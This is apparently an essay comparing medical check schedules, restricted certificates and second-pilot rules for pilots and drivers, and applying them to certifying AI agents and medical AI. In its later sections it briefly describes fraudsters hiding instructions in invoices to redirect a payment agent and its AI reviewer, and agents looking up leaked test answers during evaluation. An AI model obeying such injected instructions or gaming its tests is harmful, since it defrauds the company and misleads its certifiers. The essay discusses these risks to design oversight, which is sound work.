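Under EASA's *MED.A.030 Medical certificates*, an airline pilot's certificate lasts 12 months, but only 6 months for pilots aged 60 or over and for pilots over 40 who carry paying passengers without a second pilot. The British periods in UK CAA (2025) are the same. Under *§ 61.23 Medical certificates* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, American captains switch to examinations every 6 months at the age of 40.

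| Pilot | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Airline captain under 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Airline captain aged 40 to 59 | 12 | 6 |
| Airline captain aged 60 or over | 6 | 6 |
| Private pilot under 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Private pilot in their forties | 24 | 24 |
| Private pilot over 50 | 12 | 24 |

*Months between routine examinations for pilots flying in a crew (captains) or privately, from EASA and eCFR.*

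A 45-year-old captain therefore has twice as many medicals in the United States as in Europe, while a 55-year-old private pilot has half as many. Pilots' hearts presumably age at the same rate in both places, so some of these intervals must come from custom. In 2008 the FAA lengthened the interval to a year for first-class certificate holders under 40, after finding little or no evidence that the change would harm safety.

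Drivers face much looser schedules. A British car driver renews at 70 and then every three years, but only has to declare any medical conditions and confirm that their eyesight is good enough. A lorry driver needs a medical examination at 45, then every five years until 65, and every year after that. *Comparison of traffic collision victims between older and younger drivers* describes two other systems. New Zealand drivers need a doctor's certificate at 75, at 80 and every two years after that. South Korea cut its renewal interval for older drivers from five years to three in 2018 and added a two-hour safety class with a cognitive test, but it doesn't require a medical certificate.

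### Reviews that do not wait for the date

European pilots must also get aeromedical advice when they have an operation, start taking a medicine regularly or first need glasses. In Britain, police who attend a crash can test a driver's eyesight at the roadside and ask the DVLA to revoke the licence urgently.

In Japan, a driver aged 75 or over who ignores a traffic signal or drives the wrong way along a road has to take a cognitive test straight away and a road test at the next licence renewal, according to *Association Between Older Drivers’ Signs and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Japan*.

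A new privilege can also trigger a check. Under the EASA rules, a private pilot who wants to fly at night must be able to distinguish colours safely, and one who wants to fly on instruments must take a hearing test. The pilot's health has not changed, but the new kind of flying has extra requirements, and the examiner checks only those.

Reviews triggered by an event do not depend on a fixed interval, but they work only if the authority hears about the event. It can learn from a police record that a driver went the wrong way, but a pilot who starts taking antidepressants may not tell anyone.

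### Whether older pilots need more examinations

Cairns found that the yearly rate of unfit assessments in the UK CAA's records rose steadily with age, from 0.84 per cent among pilots under 20 to 3.38 per cent among those aged 56 to 60. The rate then fell to 2.49 per cent among those aged 61 to 65, probably in part because pilots in poor health had already retired.

Pilots aged 61 to 63 who became unfit did so sooner after their last fit assessment than younger pilots did. Cairns took this as broad support for six-monthly certificates after 60, but warned that more frequent medicals might themselves shorten the gap, which is very likely. If illnesses begin at random times and pilots report them at once, the last routine medical will be six months old on average under a yearly schedule and three months old under a six-monthly one, even if pilots' health declines no faster after 60. The steady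 rise in unfitness before 60 is better evidence for examining older pilots more often, although most unfit pilots would not have collapsed in flight.

Cairns also checked whether any of the 46 yes-or-no questions on the medical history form predicted which pilots would become unfit. None did, perhaps because a category such as "heart or vascular trouble" includes both mild and serious conditions. An examiner who only repeated the questionnaire would learn little from it.

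*Age Limitations Commercial Air Transport Pilots* (Simons, van Drongelen and colleagues, 2018), a study for EASA, estimated the risk of sudden incapacity by age. Its lower estimate used deaths from cardiovascular disease, and its upper estimate used hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies. The upper estimate passed 1 per cent a year between the ages of about 55 and 64, and 2 per cent at around 80. The study also found that 50 to 70 per cent of medical incapacitations had causes unrelated to age, such as stomach upsets and laser strikes, which no schedule of medicals would prevent.

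For heart disease, Simons and colleagues recommended a better examination. Every pilot would have a heart tracing and a risk score based partly on blood fats, and those with a high score would see a cardiologist. This addresses the second assumption, that the examiner can detect the decline. Shortening the interval between examinations is of little use if the examiner can't.

### The dispute over pilots' age limits

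An age limit applies even to pilots who would pass a medical examination. ICAO sets it at 65 for international airline flights with more than one pilot.

The United States set its first age limit for airline pilots, 60, in 1959. *The Age 60 Rule* (Wilkening, 2002), a review that argues against the limit, reports that the FAA admitted it could not yet base a retirement age on scientific facts. The head of American Airlines had asked for a limit after losing a dispute over the forced retirement of three captains. He sent the FAA figures showing that younger pilots needed less training to switch to jets.

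A government panel concluded in 1981 that nothing medically special happens at 60, but recommended keeping the age-60 rule while the FAA collected data on older pilots. The FAA proposed a programme to collect the data but withdrew it within two years. The panel had relied partly on a study in which accidents seemed to jump at exactly 60. According to Wilkening, the study had lowered younger pilots' accident rate by including their airline hours, which were very safe. Older pilots had no such hours because the rule barred them from airline flying.

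Congress raised the American retirement age for airline pilots to 65 in 2007. In 2025 the airlines' trade association, IATA, asked ICAO's member states to raise the international limit to 67. They declined, and Jordaan's *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly (AVMED)* records that they considered the medical science inconclusive. ALPA, the pilots' union, welcomed the decision in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025), while IATA stressed broad support for collecting data on a higher limit. A Senate bill to raise the American limit followed in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Let Experienced Pilots Fly Act* (2026).

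Both sides of the debate over a fixed retirement age for pilots have money at stake. Airlines want to keep experienced pilots, and a fixed age helps younger pilots get promoted. Wilkening reports that the pilots' union fought the old limit until its membership became younger in the 1970s, and then defended it.

The age limit also prevents authorities from collecting the evidence they need to judge it. In a survey by ICAO (2025), 70 of 193 states replied, and the results were too limited to support a decision. Authorities had no information about pilots' health after retirement. Nine of the states that replied let pilots over 65 fly in crews on domestic flights, so they could collect some of the missing data.

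### Private pilots with fewer medicals

Since May 2017, many American private pilots have been able to fly under BasicMed instead of renewing their third-class medical certificate. To qualify, they must have held a certificate at some point since July 2006. They need an examination by any licensed doctor every 48 months and a medical education course every 24 months. A pilot over 40 with a third-class certificate must see an FAA examiner every 24 months. BasicMed is therefore a rare chance to study the effects of less frequent and less specialised examinations.

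*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) estimates 7.3 accidents per 100,000 flight hours under BasicMed and 7.0 among pilots with third-class medical certificates. After adjustment for age, flying hours and other differences, the odds of an accident were 9 per cent higher under BasicMed, but the plausible range was from 9 per cent lower to 30 per cent higher. The study covered only the first 32 months of BasicMed, and half of the BasicMed pilots who had accidents had seen an FAA examiner within the previous 2.9 years.

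Accident totals are also a poor way to judge a medical examination. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, counted 2,128 accidents and incidents from human error among third-class pilots and 15 from medical causes. Even if weaker examinations had tripled the medical cases, the total would have risen by less than 2 per cent, too little for Mills and Greenhaw to detect. BasicMed pilots had two medical cases, far too few for a comparison.

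Death records show a clearer difference. *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022) followed about 29,000 BasicMed pilots and 28,000 third-class pilots for up to 32 months. Strokes and heart attacks killed 39 of the BasicMed pilots and five of the third-class pilots. The BasicMed pilots were much older, but their risk was still three times as high after adjusting for age and for past conditions that had required a special certificate. Because one group had only five deaths, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8.

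Norris and colleagues offer two explanations. Pilots with health problems may have chosen BasicMed because they expected to fail the stricter medical, or their care may have worsened once the FAA stopped supervising it. The first probably accounts for more of the difference, because the follow-up was short and cancer deaths were also twice as high, even though aviation medicals do little to detect cancer. If so, the stricter medical had been keeping some ill pilots out of the air, partly by discouraging them from applying. *Aeromedical hazard comparison of FAA medically certified third-class and medically uncertified pilots* (Ricaurte, Mills and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of pilots who had accidents, similarly found signs of medical hazard in 25 per cent of those with certificates and 59 per cent of those without.

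The older examinations seem to have filtered out some pilots at higher risk of dying suddenly. No one yet knows whether this prevented enough crashes to justify the cost of the examinations. Strokes and heart attacks killed about 0.06 per cent of BasicMed pilots a year, and most of these pilots spend very little of the year flying, so few of the deaths were likely to happen in flight.

### Older drivers and the people who stop driving

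The best-known comparison of age-based renewal for drivers is between Finland, which required regular medical checks from the age of 70, and Sweden, which had no age-based checks. Hakamies-Blomqvist, Johansson and Lundberg reported in 1996 that the Finnish checks had not visibly reduced older drivers' crashes. Older people outside cars, such as pedestrians, also died at a higher rate in Finland, and the researchers suspected that some of them had lost their licences. The two countries may differ in other ways that affect these rates, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

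Denmark added a cognitive test to licence renewal for older drivers in 2006. Siren and Meng compared data from before and after the change and found in 2012 that fatal crashes involving older drivers had not changed significantly, while deaths among older pedestrians and cyclists had risen. Denmark dropped its age-based medical checks in 2017.

Japan has been moving the other way. It introduced a cognitive test for drivers aged 75 and over in 2009, and since 2017 drivers with suspected dementia have had to see a doctor, according to *News Coverage of Older Drivers’ Fatal Car Crashes*. Inada and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the 2017 change had prevented about 3,700 collisions by the end of 2019 but led to about 960 more injuries among older pedestrians and cyclists, though the injury estimate was very uncertain, with a lower limit close to zero. An increase in cycling injuries is plausible,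 because a fifth of older Japanese people who give up their licences take up cycling, according to *Trends in and Risk Factors for Bicycle-Related Mortality*. *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* cites research linking the loss of driving to depression and worse general health.

*Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* reports that about half of the older drivers who caused fatal accidents in 2018 had shown no decline on the Japanese test. Critics of the test cite this figure, and it does show that the test misses many dangerous drivers, but the test could still be useful. If three-quarters of all older drivers showed no decline (an invented share) and caused half of the fatal accidents, a driver who did show a decline would be three times as likely to cause one as a driver who didn't.

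### Why a date suits AI agents badly

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights stay the same until someone replaces them, so a fixed model does not age. An agent built on it changes abruptly, when someone installs new weights, rewrites its instructions, connects a tool or widens its permissions.

This undermines the first assumption behind examination by date. A new set of instructions can make an agent dangerous within minutes, so L in the earlier formula is close to zero and no practical interval between examinations is short enough. If a developer updates an agent every month and a regulator tests it once a year, eleven of the twelve versions will go into use untested. Requiring a review before each update is released would prevent this.

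The second assumption, that a repeat examination detects a decline, also fails for a fixed agent. A pilot's blood pressure can change within a year, so a new reading gives the doctor new information. But a fixed agent that repeats the same test will get the same result, apart from chance, so the tester learns little unless the test is different.

An agent's surroundings do change gradually, though. Suppliers redesign their invoices and banks update their websites, and each small change can make the original test less like the real work. This gradual change is the closest counterpart to ageing, and regularly reviewing a sample of the agent's real work would detect it better than repeating the original test.

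Reviews triggered by change should also be easier to enforce for software than for people, who can hide an illness. A computer can calculate a digital fingerprint of an agent's weights, instructions and tool settings, and block the agent from running if the fingerprint doesn't match the one on its certificate. But a company that rents a model from a developer usually can't inspect the weights, so the developer would have to declare every change. The fingerprint also wouldn't cover the web pages and emails the agent reads.

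### Which changes should count

Requiring a full examination after every edit would be expensive, and developers might then put off fixing known faults, much as pilots put off seeing a doctor. A regulator has to decide which changes need a full examination and which need only a short check.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan with their applications, under guidance it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the device must achieve and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This would work well for an agent's routine updates, because the developer and the regulator would agree on the tests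 before there was pressure to release an update.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Certificates from outside assessors also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025. A developer may need to test a changed system to find out whether the change affects compliance, and therefore whether the Act requires a new assessment. A short set of tests after every change would help, with a full assessment if any result changed.

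The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. That may be a sensible way to assign legal responsibility, but it would not work for deciding when to retest an agent, because a dangerous change, such as giving the agent access to a bank account, can require no training.

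### Why keep a date as well

Some risks grow even if the agent does not change. Attackers keep learning, so an agent that resisted every known attack in January may fail against a new one in June. Customers may also start using it for work that nobody tested, such as paying staff expenses when it was certified for suppliers' invoices. Neither development would change the agent's fingerprint, so neither would trigger a review.

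Leaked test questions mostly spoil the test for later models, because a model can't have memorised questions that leaked after its training ended. But an agent with web access can look up the answers during the test, and a developer who has seen the questions can write instructions that help the agent pass. A scheduled review therefore needs fresh questions and current attacks. Rerunning the same benchmark every year, as some have proposed for clinical AI, would miss most of these problems.

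An expiry date also makes the developer responsible for showing that the agent is still safe enough. Without one, a regulator must gather evidence before withdrawing a certificate.

The date of the next examination should probably depend on use as well as time. American aircraft that carry passengers for hire need an inspection every year and another after every 100 hours of flight. An agent's certificate could expire after six months or a stated number of runs, whichever came first. No study supports six months in particular, and the interval should be shorter if testers keep finding new attacks that work before it ends.

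### An agent that gains access to payments

Suppose a company's agent has a certificate for reading invoices, matching them to contracts and drafting payments for a clerk to send. The company now wants the agent to send the payments itself. The model and its main instructions will stay the same.

Like the private pilot who adds a night rating, the agent needs a new examination only for what the new privilege requires. Its record of reading amounts and matching contracts is still relevant. But the payment tool's description becomes part of the model's input, so it may change the agent's behaviour. The tester should therefore repeat a sample of the old tests with the tool connected, and repeat them all if the results differ.

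The acceptable failure rate needs to be recalculated. The hypothetical agent in the earlier example caused one harmful event a year when only one misstep in 100 could do harm. If access to payments means that half of its missteps can do harm, it will cause 50 a year.

To get back to one harmful event a year, the agent's misstep rate would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 1.5 million runs without a misstep, up from 30,000. The agent's old test results no longer support its certificate, even though the agent has not become worse.

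Those runs should use a simulated bank and include duplicate invoices, prices above the contracted amount and requests to change a supplier's account number. The tester also has to repeat every attack test, because a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice could previously get only a bad draft but can now get money. The company's own checks need retesting too, because a check that caught nine errors in ten before a clerk sent the payments may catch none in time if the agent pays immediately.

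If the company can't afford 1.5 million runs, it can keep the clerk, and the original certificate would still apply as long as the clerk actually reads the drafts.

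## Restricted certificates, second pilots and supervised starts

A restricted certificate is valid only under stated conditions. An AI agent that may draft payments only while a clerk reads the drafts has, in effect, a restricted certificate. Doctors often issue restricted certificates because many pilots and drivers are safe enough for some kinds of work but not for others. The New Zealand CAA publishes the scale it uses to turn a pilot's yearly risk of incapacitation into a decision.

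| Yearly risk | Professional pilot | Private pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Unrestricted certificate | Unrestricted certificate |
| 1% to 2% | Restricted certificate, for example no passenger flights as the only pilot | Unrestricted certificate |
| 2% to 4% | Probably no certificate | Possibly a certificate, with or without conditions |
| Above 4–5% | Probably no certificate | Probably no certificate |

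*Likely outcomes of a medical assessment, from New Zealand CAA.*

A pilot who had a small heart attack six months ago and now has normal heart tests might fall in the second row. The restriction limits how many people another heart attack could kill, but it doesn't improve the pilot's heart health.

### Conditions written on the certificate

EASA has eighteen standard codes for limitations. Some require equipment, such as glasses, hearing aids, an artificial limb or hand controls. A pilot who needs glasses must carry a spare pair, and one who needs hearing aids must carry spare batteries. Other codes limit the flying, for example to daylight for a private pilot who confuses colours, or to flights without passengers.

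The multi-pilot limitation, "valid only as or with qualified co-pilot", also sets conditions for the other pilot, who must be fully qualified on the aircraft, under 60 and free of the same limitation. A pilot's certificate can't show who the other pilot will be, so the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.100(c) Composition of flight crew* makes the airline responsible for the pairing.

The ban on pairing two such pilots is stricter than simple arithmetic would suggest. If each has a 2 per cent yearly risk of collapse and the risks are independent, both would collapse during the same one-hour flight about once in 190 billion flights. The rule does not explain the ban, but one possible reason is that the collapses are not independent. A pilot with heart disease who has to land alone beside an unconscious colleague is under great strain, which could bring on a heart attack in that pilot too.

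According to the Croatian Civil Aviation Agency's *OML Valid only as, or with, a qualified co-pilot* (2026), a pilot with this limitation may still fly a light aircraft alone for pleasure with a valid Class 2 certificate. The pilot may also work as an instructor, but may not train student private pilots before their first solo flight. Presumably this is because a beginner could not land the aircraft if the instructor collapsed.

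### The medical flight test

Under the federal rule in eCFR, the FAA can give a Statement of Demonstrated Ability to a pilot who fails a medical standard if the condition will not change, such as a missing limb, and the pilot can fly without endangering the public. The FAA often decides whether the pilot can fly safely with a single medical flight test, in which the pilot shows that they can compensate for the deficit.

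The statement has no expiry date, but the FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners* explains that it lapses if the deficit becomes worse than the statement describes. At later medicals the examiner checks only whether the deficit has worsened in this way. A pilot whose condition may progress, such as one with heart disease, instead gets a time-limited certificate and repeat examinations.

One test can be enough here because the impairment is persistent and, unlike dementia, does not get worse. But the result may apply only to the cockpit in which the pilot took the test, so EASA can restrict a pilot to the aircraft type they have shown they can handle.

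A developer could treat a stable weakness in an agent the same way, although this is an inference from the aviation rules. If an agent misreads photographs of receipts but works well with a tool that converts them to text, its certificate could be valid only when it uses that tool in the accounting software it was tested in. The certificate would lapse when the developer replaced the model.

### Whether restricted drivers crash less

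Licensing authorities can also restrict a driver to daylight, low speeds, certain kinds of trip or an area near home. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reports that 49 states can impose at least some restrictions of this kind. In Iowa, older drivers who might otherwise lose their licences can take a test on the roads they normally use. If they pass, they may drive on those roads.

NHTSA compared crash rates before and after drivers received restrictions. The rates fell in Iowa and Maryland but rose slightly in Virginia. In Iowa, limits on speed and location were associated with a drop of about 25 per cent, while restricting drivers to daylight made no difference. NHTSA's explanation is that many older drivers have already given up driving at night, so the restriction does not change their driving.

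These comparisons have the same weakness as Ontario's figures on doctors' warnings, since a crash may have prompted the restriction. Restricted drivers still crash more than unrestricted drivers of the same age, but the authority restricted them because they were already more dangerous, so the difference doesn't show that restrictions fail.

*The impact of restricted driver's licenses on crash risk for older drivers*, a systematic review, covered seven studies with more than 2.1 million participants. The studies were too different for their results to be combined. The reviewers called the results mixed but promising, and thought restrictions might work for drivers who have few health conditions and need few restrictions.

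The daylight result is the most useful for anyone restricting an AI agent. Taking away a tool the agent never uses looks like a precaution on the certificate but doesn't prevent any failures. The agent's logs would show which tools it uses and in which kinds of task it makes mistakes.

### Why a second pilot works

In the 1 per cent rule, the second pilot makes a colleague's collapse a thousand times less dangerous. That depends on four conditions, which no regulator sets out as a list but which run through the rules and the training:

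1. The second pilot has a separate body, so one pilot's heart attack leaves the other well.
2. The second pilot has trained to notice when a colleague stops functioning.
3. The second pilot can take over, being qualified on the aircraft and seated at working controls.
4. There is time to do so before the aircraft is in danger.

EASA's rules for private pilots who must fly with a safety pilot explicitly cover the second and third conditions. The safety pilot must sit at dual controls and should know what kind of incapacity to expect. Some illnesses also help meet the fourth condition. According to the Croatian agency, a migraine or a heart problem may give early warning, so the other pilot can take over before the symptoms are at their worst.

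### When the second pilot is asleep

The proposal to let one pilot sleep during the cruise is meant to save airlines money on long flights. Two pilots would share the rest time that three or four share now, so each could sleep longer. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

The pilots' union ALPA reprinted *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* in October 2025. The union has jobs at stake, but specialists in aviation medicine and related research wrote the article. It warns that a pilot who loses consciousness while flying may be unable to wake the other pilot in time. A pilot who does wake may be groggy, and existing data from long flights can't predict how well that pilot would perform, because those flights always have two pilots awake at the controls and the others have ample time to wake up.

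Less dramatic failures worry them too. A tired or preoccupied pilot may not realise that their judgement has slipped, or may deny it, and at present the main protection is a colleague who notices. A pilot with an upset stomach would also have to wake the other to go to the toilet.

The two pilots still have separate bodies, but the sleeping one can't notice anything, takes longer to take over and has less time to act. If the pilot flying the cruise alone is at the 1 per cent limit, the sleeping pilot can fail to rescue the flight in no more than one collapse in 1,000 without exceeding the rule's accident budget. The original rule was based on the assumption that an alert pilot near the ground would fail in one collapse in 100.

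EASA began studying single-pilot operations in 2021. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the study concluded more research and new technology were needed. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current cockpits could not adequately reduce: incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

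The research came from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. According to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the centre reported that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". That is weaker than a finding that the flights would be dangerous, but it is enough to stop them because the industry has to show that a new arrangement is as safe as the one it replaces. Someone who proposes to remove the human reviewer from an agent's work could reasonably face the same burden of proof.

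### An agent with someone watching

A clerk who approves an agent's payments meets the first condition better than any second pilot does, since a person and a language model have very little in common. But the clerk has to look at the invoice and the contract. If the clerk reads only the agent's summary, an error in it will mislead the clerk too.

Reviewers' time and attention are harder to secure. The invented invoice agent carries out 10 million runs a year. At one minute per run, reviewing them all would take about 170,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time clerks. If use grew a hundredfold, the company would need 10,000 clerks. If the agent made one mistake in every 10,000 runs, each clerk would see about one a month, and after weeks of correct drafts a clerk could easily approve the next one without reading it.

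Airlines deal with this by staging pilot incapacitations in the simulator. A company could slip faulty drafts into the clerk's pile and count how many the clerk catches. Without such a count, the assumption that the checks catch nine missteps in ten is only a guess.

A second AI model can review every draft without the lapses that boredom causes in people, but it may share some of the agent's flaws. Suppose the reviewer catches nine in ten of the agent's missteps when the two models' flaws are unrelated. If half of the missteps come from a shared flaw, and the reviewer catches none of those but still catches nine in ten of the rest, it will miss 55 missteps in 100 instead of ten. The example's one harmful event a year then becomes five or six.

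A model from another developer is probably a better choice, but it may have learned from much of the same text. It also reads the same invoice, so instructions that a fraudster has hidden there can reach both models, much as one bad meal can disable both pilots. The company can test both models on the same set of known errors to measure how often they miss the same ones. If each misses 10 per cent and their misses are independent, both will miss about 1 per cent of the errors. If they both miss the same 8 per cent, the second model adds very little.

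The third condition is easier to meet for agents than for pilots. Someone has to land an aircraft, but a reviewer can usually stop an agent and leave the invoice unpaid until morning. Stopping could do damage in some cases, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database.

The company can also give the reviewer more time to find errors, for example by holding payments for a day before they leave the account. If the agent can delete files permanently, the reviewer has to catch a mistaken deletion before it happens.

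### Utah's supervised start

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to adults. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The state has relaxed some of its rules for the trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits that relief to the services described in the company's proposal and makes clear that Utah does not endorse the product.

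Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No stated limit | A doctor reviews at least 10% each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | None stated |

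*The stages of the trial, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).*

Other accounts differ on the details. The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told the local broadcaster KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 more patients, for a total of 600 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a single doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

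To move up a stage, the system must agree with the doctors in 95 per cent of cases and cause no serious harm, and Utah must approve the move in writing. If a patient is seriously harmed, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors review everything.

The first stage meets all four conditions fairly well. The doctors are separate from the system, they can recognize a bad prescription, they can block it, and a patient with acne can wait. Two doctors are better than one, although both could miss the same error if they relied on the same poor photographs. In the second stage, a doctor may not find an error until a week after the patient has started treatment. In the third, up to nine in ten prescriptions get no review unless something goes wrong.

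### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

If the first 100 patients all get sound prescriptions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the error rate. After 500 patients without an error, the limit is 0.6 per cent, or about 1 in 170. A system that made a dangerous error once in 1,000 patients would have a 90 per cent chance of making none in the first 100 and a 61 per cent chance of making none in the first 500. If it made one in 10,000, its chance of making none in the first 500 would be 95 per cent.

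The trial allows doctors to disagree with one prescription in twenty. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases. With one prescription per patient, a system with a true agreement rate of 96 per cent would reach 95 agreements out of 100 about four times in five, and one with a true rate of 92 per cent would do so nearly one time in five. The agreement rate also counts a slightly different choice of cream the same as a missed skin cancer.

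Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none of them had contained a dangerous error, that would put the rate of such errors below about 3 in 10,000, which is much stronger evidence than the trial's first two stages can provide. But Fadul did not say how many errors the company found.

Monthly samples in the third stage add evidence slowly. If the system issues 10,000 prescriptions and ten are dangerous, a random 10 per cent sample has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. The separate review of side effects would catch some of them, but only after the patient had noticed something wrong.

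Utah has already had to correct one of its thresholds. In an earlier trial, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. It was due to move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely used group of medicines could have qualified based almost entirely on the system's record with other groups. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group. It has also removed two drugs from the trial's list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

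The new rule follows the same reasoning as EASA's restriction of some pilots to one type of aircraft. But after 250 prescriptions without an error in each group, the error rate in each could still be 1.2 per cent. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the state's approach a flawed playbook and urged readers to be wary. Utah's Medical Board has also raised concerns about how the state supervises the prescribing trials.

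### What a short list of treatments adds

Nolla's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, all applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

This list limits the harm from an error even if nobody knows how often errors happen, which 500 clean cases can't do. A system with an error rate of 1 in 200 could still have 500 clean cases, and if it went on to treat 100,000 people, about 500 of them would get the wrong prescription. Most of those patients would probably have sore skin or acne that didn't improve, but if the list included isotretinoin, the same error rate could lead to birth defects.

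The list helps less when it doesn't include the right treatment. A patient whose spot is a skin cancer may lose months using an acne cream, even a mild one. The exclusions also depend partly on what patients report, and a patient may not yet know that she is pregnant.

Fadul hopes to extend the system to patients from the age of 13, and the company is considering adding birth control. A good record with acne creams would be little evidence of the risks of hormonal contraception, so the state would need to start again with full review for the new drugs.

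The company with the invoice agent could use a similar list. It might let the agent pay only suppliers already on file, into accounts already on file, and never more than £500 at a time. A fraudster who persuaded the agent to change an account number would then get nothing, even if the agent made far more mistakes than its tests had suggested. The bank's software has to enforce these limits, because an agent tricked into making a payment may also ignore its own rules.

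## Proposals to license machines, and who would examine them

Researchers have proposed licences for machines since at least 2015, first for self-driving cars, then for military drones and more recently for medical AI. Most of the proposals copy the driving test or the doctor's professional licence, so they would check whether a machine is competent. An aviation doctor instead estimates how likely a competent person is to fail in the coming year.

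### Driving tests for cars without drivers

The University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* describes a proposal by two transport researchers, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, that self-driving cars be required to pass a licensing test. Most driving tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and physical control of the car. Self-driving cars vary much as drivers do, because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software. A car that copes with a clear road may not recognise a flooded one.

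Many places license young drivers in stages, but Sivak and Schoettle thought the reasoning behind this did not apply to self-driving cars. A teenager who practises in easy conditions becomes a better driver in hard ones, but a car that lacks the hardware or software for snow will not gain it by driving in sunshine. They made an exception for cars whose manufacturer chose to limit them. Such a car could get a provisional licence that excluded night and snow, then a full one after an upgrade and a new test, much like a pilot's restricted certificate. Their claim about experience holds for a fixed version of the software, although manufacturers can use records from easy roads to train the next version.

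London and Danks (2018) argued in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that an examiner can reasonably assume that a person who knows the rules and can manage a simple course also has the abilities needed on unfamiliar roads, but cannot assume this of a car. They preferred to approve vehicles in stages, as regulators do with drugs. Developers would start with simulations and closed tracks, move to monitored driving on real roads, and finish with trials that measure reliability.

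The regulator would approve a vehicle only for the conditions it was tested in. A lorry approved for a few fixed routes between depots would need a new approval before it could deliver throughout the city, even if its hardware and software were unchanged. For the same reason, London and Danks considered a record of two million accident-free miles relatively uninformative unless the developer also reported the kinds of road and traffic involved.

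The driving test still has supporters. Henry Liu, an American researcher, has proposed one for robot cars. He told Fortune (2024) that a company ready for large-scale deployment should pass it easily, but acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026), Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Even if they are right, people can trust a test that misses dangerous faults.

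The Technical University of Munich has offered developers a symbolic "Autonomous Driver Licence" for completing a drive in and around the city. According to TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving*, developers would get a data set of the entire route beforehand and an award ceremony with publicity. A developer could tune a car to that route and learn little about how it would drive on another. After a research car completed a test drive in Berlin, the president of Germany's TÜV Association said the drive showed that autonomous driving was technically possible in complex city traffic, All About Industries reports. One good drive supports that claim but can't show how often the car would crash.

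### Licences for drones, clinical AI and agents

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, studied licensing for military systems that act on their own. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) concluded that traditional testing would generally not be enough. They proposed basing a licence on "dependability cases", each containing a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For example, the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles might depend on a narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight, which the developer would have to support separately.

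The licence would cover only certain missions in certain conditions. A reconnaissance drone that performs poorly in high winds might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground. Later it could qualify for stronger winds or for ground with obstacles, but not both at once, and finally for general use. Tate and colleagues compared this to a driving licence, which may depend on the applicant's age, training and record as well as the road test. They also warned that testing might never end for a system that keeps learning.

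The most detailed recent proposals concern medical AI. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that current American rules for medical software suit narrow tools, such as a program that reads one kind of scan, and that models able to do many jobs need a licence more like a clinician's. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how this would work.

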